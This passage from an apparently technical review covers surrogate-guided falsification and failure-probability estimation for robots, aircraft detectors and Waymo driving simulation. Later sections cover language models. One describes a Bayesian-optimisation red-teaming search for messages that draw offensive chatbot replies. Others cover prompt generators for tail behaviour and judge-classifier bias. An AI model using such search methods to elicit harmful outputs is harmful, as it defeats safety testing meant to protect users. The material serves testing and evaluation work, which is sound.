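Yeh suggests that weighting scores by operating density is part of the reason. Searches outside the pool need this weighting to avoid configurations that practically never occur, but it also draws tests towards the single most likely failure. On a simulated 23-bar truss, the surrogate classified failures further away as safe, which accounted for almost all of the underestimate. Yeh did not test the effect of the weighting separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

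### Choosing several tests at once

A tester with five simulators needs five configurations at a time. The five with the best scores are usually close together, so after running one, the tester would learn little from the other four.

Kriging believer is a simple remedy. After choosing the first configuration, the tester assumes that its run returned exactly the predicted margin, updates the surrogate and chooses the second. This assumed result leaves all the predicted margins unchanged but reduces the uncertainty near the first configuration.

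Suppose these are the three best candidates, and the surrogate's errors at 1.60 and 1.62 m/s have a correlation of 0.99:

| Speed | Predicted distance | U score | U score after choosing 1.60 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 m/s | 0.140 ± 0.040 m | 1.0 | – |
| 1.62 m/s | 0.141 ± 0.040 m | 1.03 | 7.3 |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.180 ± 0.050 m | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The update moves the second test from 1.62 m/s to 0.30 m/s, which might belong to a different failure mode.

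Other methods build diversity into the score. One groups the most doubtful configurations into clusters and takes one from each. Another reduces the scores of configurations near those already in the batch. For the searches outside the pool, Yeh adds a penalty based on log(1 − ρ²) for each pair of configurations, where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's errors at the two configurations. The penalty is about −3.9 for a correlation of 0.99 and −0.01 for 0.1. Kriging believer with a pool reached Yeh's stopping rule in fewer tests than the best of these searches in all four comparisons that could distinguish them. Yeh added two of those comparisons after seeing earlier results. Sinha and colleagues also build their batches one configuration at a time, because comparing every possible combination would take too long.

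Diversity terms spread the tests over regions that the surrogate already predicts to be possibly unsafe. Some tests have to go elsewhere to find a failure mode in a region that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe. Moss and colleagues do this by rotating between criteria, one of which only explores uncertain regions.

### Comparing criteria for falsification

Ramezani and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and other institutions, compared four criteria on 11 control problems that are hard to falsify. They used each criterion within TuRBO, a local-surrogate method, again making 20 attempts per problem of up to 1,000 runs each. A negative score means failure, and they tested probability of improvement with target scores of 0 and −1.

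The table shows the average success rate, calculated from their results for each problem. Their own averages differ by up to about two percentage points for two of the methods. The last column leaves out the problem involving a line of cars following each other.

| Method | All 11 problems | Without the car-following problem |
|---|---|---|
| TuRBO, lower confidence bound | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| TuRBO, Thompson sampling | 75.9% | 79.0% |
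| TuRBO, probability of improvement, target −1 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| TuRBO, probability of improvement, target 0 | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Line search without a surrogate | 64.5% | 70.0% |
| πBO | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 15.9% | 17.5% |

Ramezani and colleagues conclude that the lower confidence bound is the best choice, partly because it is easier to set up than probability of improvement, which needs a target score. The four criteria they compared did about equally well on ten of the eleven problems. The lower confidence bound's lead in success rate comes from the car-following problem, where it succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 60% for probability of improvement with a target of −1, 45% for Thompson sampling and none for probability of improvement with a target of 0. The researchers explain that the lowest achievable score on that problem was close to −1, so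 a target of −1 fitted it better than 0. Testers rarely know the lowest achievable score in advance, which makes the target hard to choose.

On these problems, where searching extreme settings mostly fails, switching from a global to a local surrogate mattered much more than changing the infill criterion.

πBO multiplies the criterion by a distribution that represents the tester's guess about where failures lie, and reduces the weight of that guess as runs accumulate. Ramezani and colleagues guessed that failures would lie near the limits of each variable. With 40 variables, the wrong guess was costly, and πBO succeeded in only one of 60 attempts at three transmission problems. On a transmission problem with ten variables, where failures also lay away from the limits, it succeeded in 90%.

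### Estimating a probability from 55 runs

Huang, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Accelerated Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design via Conditional Density Estimation and Informative Data*, tested a criterion for estimating failure probabilities. The criterion chooses the run that should give the most information about margins near the predicted edge of the failure region. In their first problem, two variables follow standard normal distributions and the system fails outside the circle x₁² + x₂² = 12.

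They started with 10 runs, and the surrogate fitted to these estimated a failure probability of 0.95. After 45 more runs, chosen by the criterion, the estimate was 0.002516, within 2.3% of their reference value of 0.00246. For comparison, they also fitted surrogates to 55 runs at random configurations and to 55 from a Latin hypercube, which spreads runs evenly over the range of each variable. Random testing without a surrogate would need about 780,000 runs for a relative standard error of 2.3%.

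The second problem was the four-branch system, a standard benchmark with four failure modes and sharp corners in the edge of the failure region:

| Problem | Runs | Error with chosen runs | Error with random runs | Error with Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 55 | 2.3% | 62.8% | 13.8% |
| Four-branch | 50 | 4.1% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Four-branch | 110 | 2.0% | 47.8% | 4.5% |

The reference values are estimates from a million random samples, with a standard error of about 2%. For the circle, the exact probability is e⁻⁶, or 0.00248, so the true error was 1.5%. For the four-branch system, the errors with chosen runs rise to 5.3% and 3.2% when measured against Yeh's estimate of 0.002225, which used a billion samples. The advantage over random runs remains large, but the Latin hypercube with 110 runs is only slightly worse, with an error of 5.7%.

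Huang and colleagues report no repeated trials, so an unusually good or bad set of initial runs could have affected any of these figures. The circle is also an easy case for their criterion, because the criterion ignores how common each configuration is in use, and all points on the circle are equally common.

Choosing a run took 274 seconds on the circle problem, compared with 3,251 seconds for a basic version of the same method. If a simulation takes one minute, the tester could run four simulations in the time it takes to choose one. The method therefore makes most sense for simulations that take much longer than a few minutes.

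### When to stop testing

A falsification search can stop at the first failure. If it finds none, the tester has to decide when to give up, and even a long search can miss failures that exist. On the car-following problem, probability of improvement with a target of 0 found no failure in 20 attempts of 1,000 runs each, while the lower confidence bound found a failure in 19 of its 20 attempts.

*Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) describes three kinds of stopping rule for estimating a failure probability, one of which uses the infill criterion itself. AK-MCS, for example, stops when every configuration in its pool has a U score above 2, so none has more than a 2.28% chance of being misclassified. The survey calls this rule extremely conservative because it leads to unnecessary runs.

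A second kind of criterion uses the surrogate's uncertainty about the failure probability. *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments* (2019) adds runs while the range of plausible failure probabilities is too wide. Yeh adds up the chances of misclassification over the pool, divides the total by the number of predicted failures, and stops when this ratio is at most 2% in two consecutive rounds. With 2,000 predicted failures in the pool, the 2% limit is 40 expected misclassifications.

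The third kind of rule stops testing when the estimate settles. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* compares the estimates from the last few rounds. Huang and colleagues propose stopping when the relative change from one round to the next is small enough. However, an estimate can also settle because all the tests are in one failure mode.

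Rules based on the surrogate's uncertainty have the same weakness, because when a surrogate confidently misses a failure mode, its error estimate includes almost none of that mode. Of Yeh's 198 runs with an unlearned mode, the 2% rule accepted 17, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true probability. The other 181 ran out of budget without meeting the rule. The rule therefore rejected most of the bad estimates, but a tester who ran out of budget might still report one.

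Yeh recommends checking whether the tests have covered every failure mode. A tester can do this in a benchmark with known modes, but in a real system they would have to look for unknown ones. Random draws from the operating distribution would eventually find them, but the rarest mode in Yeh's 20-variable problem has a probability of 0.00023. The tester would need about 13,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

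## Combining a surrogate with importance sampling to estimate failure probability

When testing stops, the tester has a few hundred runs and a surrogate fitted to them, and can use the surrogate to estimate the failure probability in two ways. A surrogate-only estimate averages the surrogate's predictions over the operating distribution p(x) and needs no further runs. A surrogate-as-proposal estimate uses the surrogate only to build a proposal distribution q(x). The tester then runs the real system on configurations drawn from q and weights each result by p(x)/q(x). This takes more runs, but an inaccurate surrogate makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided q covers every failure.

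### What a wrong surrogate does to each estimate

Suppose that in the normal example, where the failure probability is 0.00135, the surrogate puts the edge of the failure region at 2.9 or 3.1 instead of 3.

For the surrogate-only estimate, the tester draws a million configurations from p and counts those that the surrogate predicts to fail. Predictions cost almost nothing, so the sampling error is small, but the count converges to the probability of the predicted failure region instead of the real one. For the surrogate-as-proposal estimate, let q be p restricted to values beyond the predicted edge, with 1,000 real runs:

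| Predicted edge | Surrogate-only estimate | Surrogate-as-proposal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.00187 (38% too high) | 0.00135, with a relative standard error of 2% |
| 3.0 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 exactly |
| 3.1 | 0.00097 (28% too low) | 0.00097 every time |

With the edge at 2.9, every draw from q has a weight of 0.00187. About 72% of the runs fail, and 72% of 0.00187 is 0.00135. The passing runs are the surrogate's false alarms, and the estimate corrects for them. With the edge at 3.1, the estimate is 28% too low because q never produces a configuration between 3 and 3.1. Every run fails, so the scores don't vary and give no sign of the error.

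*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) therefore recommends a proposal q that concentrates on important regions without excluding any region where p is positive. In principle, q can leave out configurations that pass, but a tester with an imperfect surrogate can't be sure which ones pass.

One solution is to build q from the surrogate's predicted chance of failure, c(x), instead of a yes-or-no prediction:

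q(x) ∝ p(x) × c(x)

Suppose the surrogate still puts the edge at 3.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then assigns x = 3 a 16% chance of failure, so q produces some runs there. The estimate is unbiased again, and its relative standard error with 1,000 runs is about 2%. This works only if the surrogate's uncertainty is realistic. If there is a second failure mode below −3 but the surrogate predicts passes there with near certainty, the estimate will still miss it.

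A surrogate can also predict margins very accurately and still give a badly wrong probability. Suppose 30% of the operators' movements have speeds between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, and the robot arm keeps a distance of 0.101 m in all of them, just above the 0.10 m threshold. A surrogate whose predictions are 2 mm too low counts all of these movements as failures and adds 30 percentage points to the estimated failure probability. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) reports an earlier result that sampling a surrogate directly can give wrong estimates no matter how accurate the surrogate is.

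### Running the real system only near the threshold

In the one-sided normal example, the surrogate's mistakes all lie near the edge. The tester could run the real system there and trust the surrogate everywhere else. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) credits this hybrid method to Li and Xiu (2010). The tester draws configurations from p and runs the real system only if the predicted margin is within a chosen distance of the threshold.

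If the tester draws 74,000 configurations, enough for a 10% error, and uses a buffer of 0.2 on either side of the threshold, only about 138 need a real run. The estimate is the same as if the tester had run all 74,000, provided the surrogate is never wrong by more than 0.2.

A suitable buffer can keep the estimate's error within any chosen limit, but the right width depends on the surrogate's error, which the tester usually doesn't know. An iterative version adds real runs and updates the estimate until it stabilises. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* warns that this can resemble ordinary random testing if too many configurations need a real run. Neither version finds a failure mode that the surrogate has missed.

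*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to help build the proposal q and then to classify which draws from q are failures. This saves real runs in the final stage but can bring back the misclassification bias. While the method is learning q, the surrogate only needs to be accurate under the current proposal, not everywhere.

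### Bayesian safety validation

Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues used on their runway detector, fits a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results. In each round, it chooses three configurations, runs the system on them and refits the surrogate. Each configuration comes from a different criterion:

- Uncertainty exploration picks the highest value of σ(x) × p(x)^(1/(αt)), where σ is the surrogate's uncertainty, t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
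- Boundary refinement picks the highest value of [c(x) × (1 − c(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)^(1/(αt)). The product c × (1 − c) is largest where the predicted chance of failure is 50%.
- Failure region sampling draws at random from the predicted failure region, favouring configurations that are common in use and that the surrogate considers likely to fail.

The exponent 1/(αt) makes the search start with common configurations and move on to rare ones. With α = 1, a configuration that is 100 times as common as another has a 100-fold advantage in the first round. The advantage falls to 1.6-fold by the tenth round and 1.05-fold by the hundredth.

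For a system that gives the same result every time, the final estimate comes from the surrogate. Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 configurations and calculate

P ≈ (sum of p(x) over grid points that the surrogate predicts to fail) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points)

Moss and colleagues describe the grid calculation as a special case of importance sampling and call importance sampling estimates unbiased. But the calculation doesn't use the real system, so it can be accurate only for the surrogate's failure region. If the surrogate misclassifies part of the real failure region, a finer grid won't correct the error. The grid also limits the number of variables, as they acknowledge. With five variables at 500 points each, it would have about 31 trillion points.

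The runway test varied the aircraft's glide slope angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and its distance from the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator turned each combination into an image for the detector. Moss and colleagues assumed that angles in use cluster around 3 degrees and that the aircraft is more likely to need a detection as it gets closer.

After 333 rounds, 999 runs had produced 571 failures in several separate regions. The surrogate's estimate of the failure probability was 0.0058, about a hundredth of the share of test runs that failed. At that probability, random testing would have produced about 6 failures in 999 runs, giving a relative standard error of 41%.

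The estimate had settled after just over 400 runs, but Moss and colleagues had no true value to compare it with. Confirming it to within 10% by random testing would take about 17,000 runs. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operating distribution they chose. They were using the method to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside traditional software assurance procedures.

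### Which criteria make the estimate accurate

Moss and colleagues could measure the error on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. They fitted the same kind of surrogate to 999 runs chosen in different ways, and these are the relative errors of the resulting estimates:

| Choice of runs | One failure region | Two square regions | Three smooth regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three criteria | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
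| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |

All the baselines spread runs over the whole space without using earlier results. The three criteria reduced the error at least 20-fold on two problems. On the problem with three smooth regions, a regular grid was nearly as good.

To find out what each criterion contributed, the team repeated the problem with two square regions using only 90 runs. One region was less common in use than the other. The errors are averages over five repetitions:

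| Criteria used | Runs that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 0.036 |
| Exploration | 4% | 0.044 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.10 |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 0.18 |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.22 |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 0.25 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.94 |

Boundary refinement alone kept testing the edge of one failure region, so its estimate was off by 94%. Failure sampling alone produced the most failures, but its error was five times that of exploration alone, which found only about four failures in 90 runs. A surrogate-only estimate depends on passing runs as well as failing ones, because the passing runs mark where the failure region ends.

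With five repetitions, the difference between 0.036 for all three criteria and 0.044 for exploration alone is too small to matter. Adding only one other criterion to exploration made the estimate worse, while adding both made it slightly better, a pattern that could easily be due to chance. Using all three did find far more failures than exploration alone, which is useful to engineers who have to repair the system.

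When identical runs can have different outcomes, Moss and colleagues use real runs for the estimate. They draw configurations with probability proportional to the criteria, instead of always picking the highest value, and calculate a self-normalised importance sampling estimate. They tried this on a simulated agent that has to find its position and then stop. The rarer of two failure types, in which the agent never stops, occurred in 0.041% of 100,000 random runs and in about 9% of the runs chosen by Bayesian safety validation.

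### Waymo's two-stage estimate

Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS), which Sinha and colleagues developed at Waymo, uses a few runs to train a surrogate and the rest to estimate the failure probability by importance sampling, with the surrogate as the proposal. The operating distribution is a set of 44,911 segments of recorded driving, all equally likely. Waymo's planner had already driven each segment 32 times in simulation. A neural network summarises the start of each segment as 12 numbers, which are the inputs to a Gaussian process.

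Sinha and colleagues base the margin on the shortest time to collision in each of a segment's 32 simulations. They take the 25th percentile of these times so that a few unusual simulations don't determine the result. They set the threshold so that 1% of the segments, or about 449, count as failures. Because they have results for every segment, they can check the estimates against the true failure rate.

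To choose the learning runs, they want to reduce the variance of the surrogate's estimated failure rate. Calculating it exactly means finding how strongly the outcomes of every two segments are related, which involves about a billion pairs. They therefore use an upper bound:

variance of the estimated rate ≤ average of c(x) × (1 − c(x)) over all segments

Suppose there are two segments, each with a 50% chance of failure. The variance of their average is 0.25 if they always fail together and 0.125 if they are independent. The bound is 0.25 in both cases, so it is exact when the segments always fail together and too high otherwise. With thousands of independent segments, it would be far too high to serve as an error estimate, but BAMS uses it only to rank possible tests. It chooses the test that is expected to lower the bound most, which makes it a form of stepwise uncertainty reduction.

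BAMS can also choose between a full version of each test, which uses all 32 simulations, and a reduced version, which uses 5 of them. The full version counts as 1 unit of simulation, so the reduced version counts as 5/32, or about 0.16. The surrogate models a reduced result as the full result plus an unknown error, and estimates the typical size of that error from the data. BAMS compares tests by how much they lower the bound per unit of simulation. If a full test would lower it by 0.0010 and a reduced one by 0.0004, the reduced test is the better choice, because it lowers the bound by 0.0026 per unit.

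The learning budget is equivalent to 50 costly runs. The first 20 go to random segments, and BAMS chooses two more batches, each equivalent to 15 runs. The surrogate then stays fixed. The final step draws about 2,250 segments with probability proportional to c(x)^2.5, runs the costly version of each and weights the failures.

The Gaussian process gives every untested segment a nonzero chance of failure, so the final step can draw any of them. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. But a failure in a segment with a low predicted chance of failure has a very large weight. With the exponent of 2.5, a failure that had a predicted chance of 1% has almost 18,000 times the weight of one with a predicted chance of 50%.

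Sinha and colleagues chose the exponent that gave the lowest variance. It was much higher than 0.5, which would be the best value if the predicted chances of failure were well calibrated. This suggests that the surrogate gave too many safe segments a substantial chance of failure, which is plausible after so few learning runs. Sinha and colleagues also tuned the exponent on the same driving data, and a tester with a new system might choose a worse one.

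### How much BAMS gains

The table shows the share of the 449 failing segments that each method found in its final sample, and how precise its estimate was. The relative variance is the square of the relative standard error.

| Method | Failures found | Relative variance | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51% | 0.0085 | 9% |
| BAMS without the cheap tests | 39% | 0.0097 | 10% |
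| Surrogate with randomly chosen learning runs, cheap and costly | 46% | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cross-entropy | 10% | 0.044 | 21% |
| Random sampling, as reported | 5% | 0.135 | 37% |

On these figures, BAMS reduces the variance 16-fold compared with the random baseline, but that baseline is less precise than ordinary random testing. For 2,250 runs and a failure rate of 1%, the formula for ordinary random testing gives a relative variance of 0.044, a third of the value reported for the baseline. Sinha and colleagues gave the segments random scores and sampled according to those, which probably added variation to the weights. Compared with ordinary random testing, BAMS reduces the variance about fivefold, and cross-entropy doesn't reduce it. Ordinary random testing would need about 11,600 runs to match the precision BAMS reached with the equivalent of 2,296.

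The surrogate itself accounts for much of the gain. It found 46% of the failures with randomly chosen learning runs, compared with 51% with runs selected using the infill criterion. The tests that take less compute clearly helped BAMS find failures. Their effect on precision is less certain, because the difference between 0.0085 and 0.0097 is about the size of its standard error.

Keeping the estimate unbiased also means finding fewer failures. If the tester ran only the 2,250 segments with the highest predicted chance of failure, they would find 80% of the failures instead of 51%. But they couldn't weight those runs to estimate the failure rate, because the other segments would have no chance of being selected.

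Sinha and colleagues calculate that multilevel splitting would need at least 2,973 runs for the same precision, about 30% more than BAMS. In practice it would probably need more, because this figure assumes that splitting needs almost no simulation for the small changes it repeatedly makes to each configuration.

### Other uses of cheap simulators

The faster test in the Waymo experiment is a noisier version of the slower one. A simpler simulator, such as one in which other cars don't react to the vehicle, can also have systematic errors. If it never produces a certain kind of crash, running it more times won't reveal that crash. A surrogate-as-proposal estimate can allow for this because it uses the full simulator to determine which runs fail, but q must still be able to sample the crashes that the simpler simulator leaves out.

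Engineers have used this approach for several years. *CAMERA* (2022) builds its proposal from a Gaussian process that combines fast and slow models. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the slope of a fast model to move samples towards failure. They report lower errors, especially with many variables and few runs of the slow model. Their applications include a composite beam, with a simplified beam equation as the fast model, and a heat-flow problem, with a neural network trained in advance as the fast model.

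*SimFusion* (2026) uses low-compute and high-compute simulators to find failures in automated driving rather than to estimate their probability. Across three case studies, it found 2.1 times as many failures as testing with the high-compute simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as surrogate-assisted testing. Such a search could supply failures for building q.

### Using the same runs for learning and estimation

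BAMS uses its learning runs only to train the surrogate. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, argue that this is wasteful when a tester can do only a few hundred runs. In their method, KDE-AIS, every run helps to train the surrogate, improve q and estimate the probability.

KDE-AIS draws each batch from a mixture of the operating distribution p(x) and a smooth approximation of p(x) × c(x)^0.97. The share drawn from p(x) shrinks as testing goes on. Each run's weight is p(x) divided by the average density at x of all proposals used so far, rather than the density of the proposal that produced the run. This keeps a failure from getting a huge weight if the proposal that produced it has low density there but another has high density.

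Renganathan and Booth then add two numbers:

P ≈ surrogate's failure probability + average of [I(x) − Î(x)] × w(x) over the real runs

Here I(x) is 1 if the system fails, and Î(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure. In the normal example with a predicted edge at 2.9, the surrogate's failure probability is 0.00187. Real runs between 2.9 and 3 pass although the surrogate predicts failure, so they contribute a correction of −0.00052. This brings the sum to 0.00135.

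The correction works if it is calculated from real runs that were not used to train the surrogate. Renganathan and Booth calculate it from the training runs, and their Gaussian process has no noise term, so its predictions match those runs exactly. I(x) and Î(x) are therefore equal at every run, and the correction is zero. The sum is then just the surrogate's estimate, although they claim it is unbiased. A tester could avoid this problem by comparing each new batch with the surrogate before refitting it on that batch.

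The estimates were nevertheless accurate in their experiments, which suggests the surrogates were good. On a two-variable problem with four failure regions, the first five runs missed three, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. The estimate settled after about 100 runs when the failure probability was 0.002, and after about 200 when it was 0.00009. On the same problem, the estimate from weighted real runs alone was consistently too low, although it is unbiased in theory.

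Fewer than 100 runs were enough for a steel shaft with five variables and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. But the shaft's behaviour follows a short formula, and its failure region has a simple shape. Renganathan and Booth say the method could be slower on strongly non-smooth or discontinuous systems.

They also claim that the random draws from p prevent KDE-AIS from missing a failure region, but this guarantee is for an unlimited number of runs. If the share of random draws starts at their suggested 30% and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, 100 rounds of five runs include only about 28 random draws. The chance that at least one of them hits a failure mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.3%. If none does, the method relies on the surrogate being uncertain enough about that region to send runs there.

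Dietrich and colleagues keep learning and estimation separate. To learn where the failures are, they use a Gaussian process with the straddle criterion to search for the edge of the failure region, and they run some tests at random configurations instead. They then draw a convex shape around the predicted failure region and sample uniformly from it for the targeted part of their defensive mixture. The shape can include many safe configurations, especially if the failures are scattered, which makes the estimate less precise. They use the new runs to calculate the upper limit on the failure probability described earlier.

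### Comparing the two designs

Moss and colleagues used all 999 runs to learn where their runway detector fails and none to check the surrogate's final estimate. Sinha and colleagues used about 2% of their budget for learning and 98% for the estimate. The right split depends on the system. A surrogate can cover a two-variable space well with 999 runs, but not a 12-variable space with 50, where an estimate from the surrogate alone would be hard to trust.

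A tester who has finished Bayesian safety validation could check the predicted failure region with 100 new runs drawn from p within it. If 90% of the region really fails, these runs would measure its true failure probability with a relative standard error of about 3%. They would reveal false alarms but not failures outside the region, which the tester would have to look for with draws from elsewhere.

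### The distance from certification

Failure rates between 0.1% and 1% are very high for certification. Aviation authorities generally expect catastrophic failures of a large passenger aircraft's systems to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. For road vehicles, the ISO 26262 standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours in its most critical category.

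These targets don't apply directly to the events in the experiments, because a detector that misses the runway in one image may find it in the next, and a near-accident is not a crash. But if each run simulates one minute, one failure in a billion hours means one in 60 billion runs. A failure rate of 0.1% per run is 60 million times as high.

A surrogate-only estimate becomes unreliable long before that point. If the surrogate wrongly predicts failure in one of every million uses, it overestimates a one-in-60-billion failure probability by a factor of 60,000. A surrogate-as-proposal estimate removes those false alarms and may not need more runs as failures become rarer, as long as q covers every failure mode well. But if the surrogate misses a failure mode with a one-in-60-billion probability, a tester relying on random draws would need about 180 billion to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

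The operating distribution also limits how low a failure rate the tester can measure. In a set of 44,911 recorded segments, the lowest rate above zero is one failing segment in 44,911, or about 0.002%. To measure anything rarer, the tester needs more recordings or a model of conditions that the recordings don't contain.

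## Images, prompts and agent tasks: inputs without natural coordinates

Both methods are easy to apply to the robot arm. Its speeds have the distances required by the surrogate and the density p(x) required by the importance weights. Every run also returns a graded margin.

Prompts to a language model have no natural distance, known density or failure margin. If the model's vocabulary has 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10¹⁸⁷ possible prompts of 40 tokens. Adding the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Nobody knows how often users will send a particular prompt, and the reply is text, with no number to show how close it came to failure. Photographs and tasks for software agents raise similar problems. Testers use substitutes for all three quantities, but each substitute can hide failures or distort the estimate.

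### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

VerifAI, by Dreossi and colleagues, searches over the properties of a scene rather than over pixels, and a simulator turns each scene into an image. In one test, a self-driving car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. The variables included the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

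These variables have distances between them, and the tester can give them a distribution. But the search can only find failures that depend on a variable the tester included. If the broken-down car had always been blue, the search would not have found this failure, however many runs it used. A description can also be too coarse. If the system fails on 10% of the images that match "snow at sunset", one image that passes is weak evidence about the rest.

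### Embeddings as a search space

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or image. Inputs with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so a tester can fit a Gaussian process to these lists, as the Waymo team did with 12 numbers per driving segment.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) searched this way for messages that lead chatbots to give offensive replies. The search started with pools of 63,000 to 1 million messages. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counted as a failure. A Gaussian process predicted the scores of untested messages from their embeddings. The next message tested was the one with the highest expected improvement, after a penalty for wording that resembled earlier failures. A second version also replaced individual words in the chosen message.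 On one of the pools, with 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, this version found more than three times as many failures as earlier methods, and the failures were more varied.

The number of failures found can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the pool doesn't represent real use and the search favours messages that fail. The embedding can also hide failures, because it places messages with similar meanings together even if the system responds to them differently. If two messages have nearly the same embedding but only one causes a failure, testing the other leads the surrogate to predict that both are safe. Lee and colleagues fit a separate length scale to each component of the embedding, which helps the surrogate ignore irrelevant components but can't separate two messages that the embedding has merged.

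### A language model as the tester

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines scene descriptions with embeddings to map a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it works reliably. A language-model agent receives a description of the task and a list of categories, such as weather and time of day, and chooses one keyword from each. A converter turns the keywords into an input, which the system passes or fails. One Gaussian process per category, fitted to the keywords' embeddings, tracks where failures occur.

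In a fixed share of steps, the Gaussian processes override the agent's choice. In the algorithm, they pick the combination with the highest product of predicted failure and frequency in use. Elsewhere, Martin and colleagues say this step picks the most uncertain combination, which would be a different search.

Martin and colleagues first tested a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, with 10 digits and 10 colours. They removed one digit, one colour or ten random digit–colour pairs from its training data, so in each case they knew in advance which 10 of the 100 combinations should fail. The agent did best with the missing colour, then the missing digit, and worst with the random pairs. They attribute the difference between colour and digit to the embedding, which placed the digits closer together than the colours.

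The second system was AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories gave 1,440 combinations, and GPT-4o generated the background images. Overriding the agent's choices with those of the Gaussian processes found failures faster than overriding them with random choices, and found many more failures than the agent did alone. Letting the agent choose when to consult the Gaussian processes worked worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent sometimes repeated tests.

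Using a separate Gaussian process for each category makes it hard to represent failures that depend on a combination. If a classifier fails only on a cyan 7, one process is fitted to data in which one in ten 7s fails, and the other to data in which one in ten cyan digits fails. Neither identifies the pair, which may partly explain why the random pairs were hardest. The image generator adds another source of error, because a failure may come from a flaw in the generated image. AutoODD searches for failures but doesn't estimate their probability.

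### A generator as the operating distribution

Estimating the failure probability requires a distribution p(x) over prompts. One solution is to build a prompt generator and treat the distribution of its output as the operating distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw 200 standard normal variables and convert them into a 40-token prompt, using the token embeddings of a language model. Subset simulation works on these variables because they have a known density and the distance between two draws is defined. The margin is the length of the reply, and a reply of at least 20,000 tokens counts as a failure because it wastes computing power.

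They estimated the failure probability of the same models with prompts built from two different sets of embeddings:

| Model under test | Prompts from the model's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Only p(x) changes across each row, while the model under test stays the same, and the estimate in the first row changes almost 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same distribution, not as failure rates in use. Their prompts are also very different from ordinary messages. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the first round.

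Real conversations would give a more realistic p(x). Eshra and colleagues describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those in deployment. The method can't measure behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, which is the usual problem with random testing.

### A classifier's score as the margin

Harm is harder to measure than reply length, so testers often use a classifier or another language model as a judge. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful reply but also one harmless reply in 1,000. The judge then flags about 11 replies in 10,000, which is 11 times the true rate. More runs or better importance weights don't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the flagged rate more precise. An adaptive search can make the problem worse, since it moves towards inputs whose replies the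 judge scores highly, including harmless replies scored highly by mistake.

A judge can also miss kinds of harm it was not built to recognise, and many judges give coarse scores. If nearly every reply scores exactly 0, the surrogate cannot indicate which inputs are closer to failure, as with the car transmission whose gears were either right or wrong. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias the estimates from subset simulation.

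### Estimating the probability of a rare token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by choosing a simple setting. They estimated the probability that a language model outputs a given rare token when its input is random. In their experiments, the model always outputs the token with the highest score, or logit.

The experiments used three small transformer models and eight input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters. Each input token was drawn independently, so p(x) was a product of known probabilities. Reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. The 256 target tokens were then chosen to have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 runs. With that budget, random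 testing would produce even the most common of these tokens 0.66 times on average.

They tried two proposals for importance sampling, both of which favour inputs that raise the target token's logit. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other uses MCMC to draw whole inputs from a density proportional to

p(x) × exp(logit of the target token / T)

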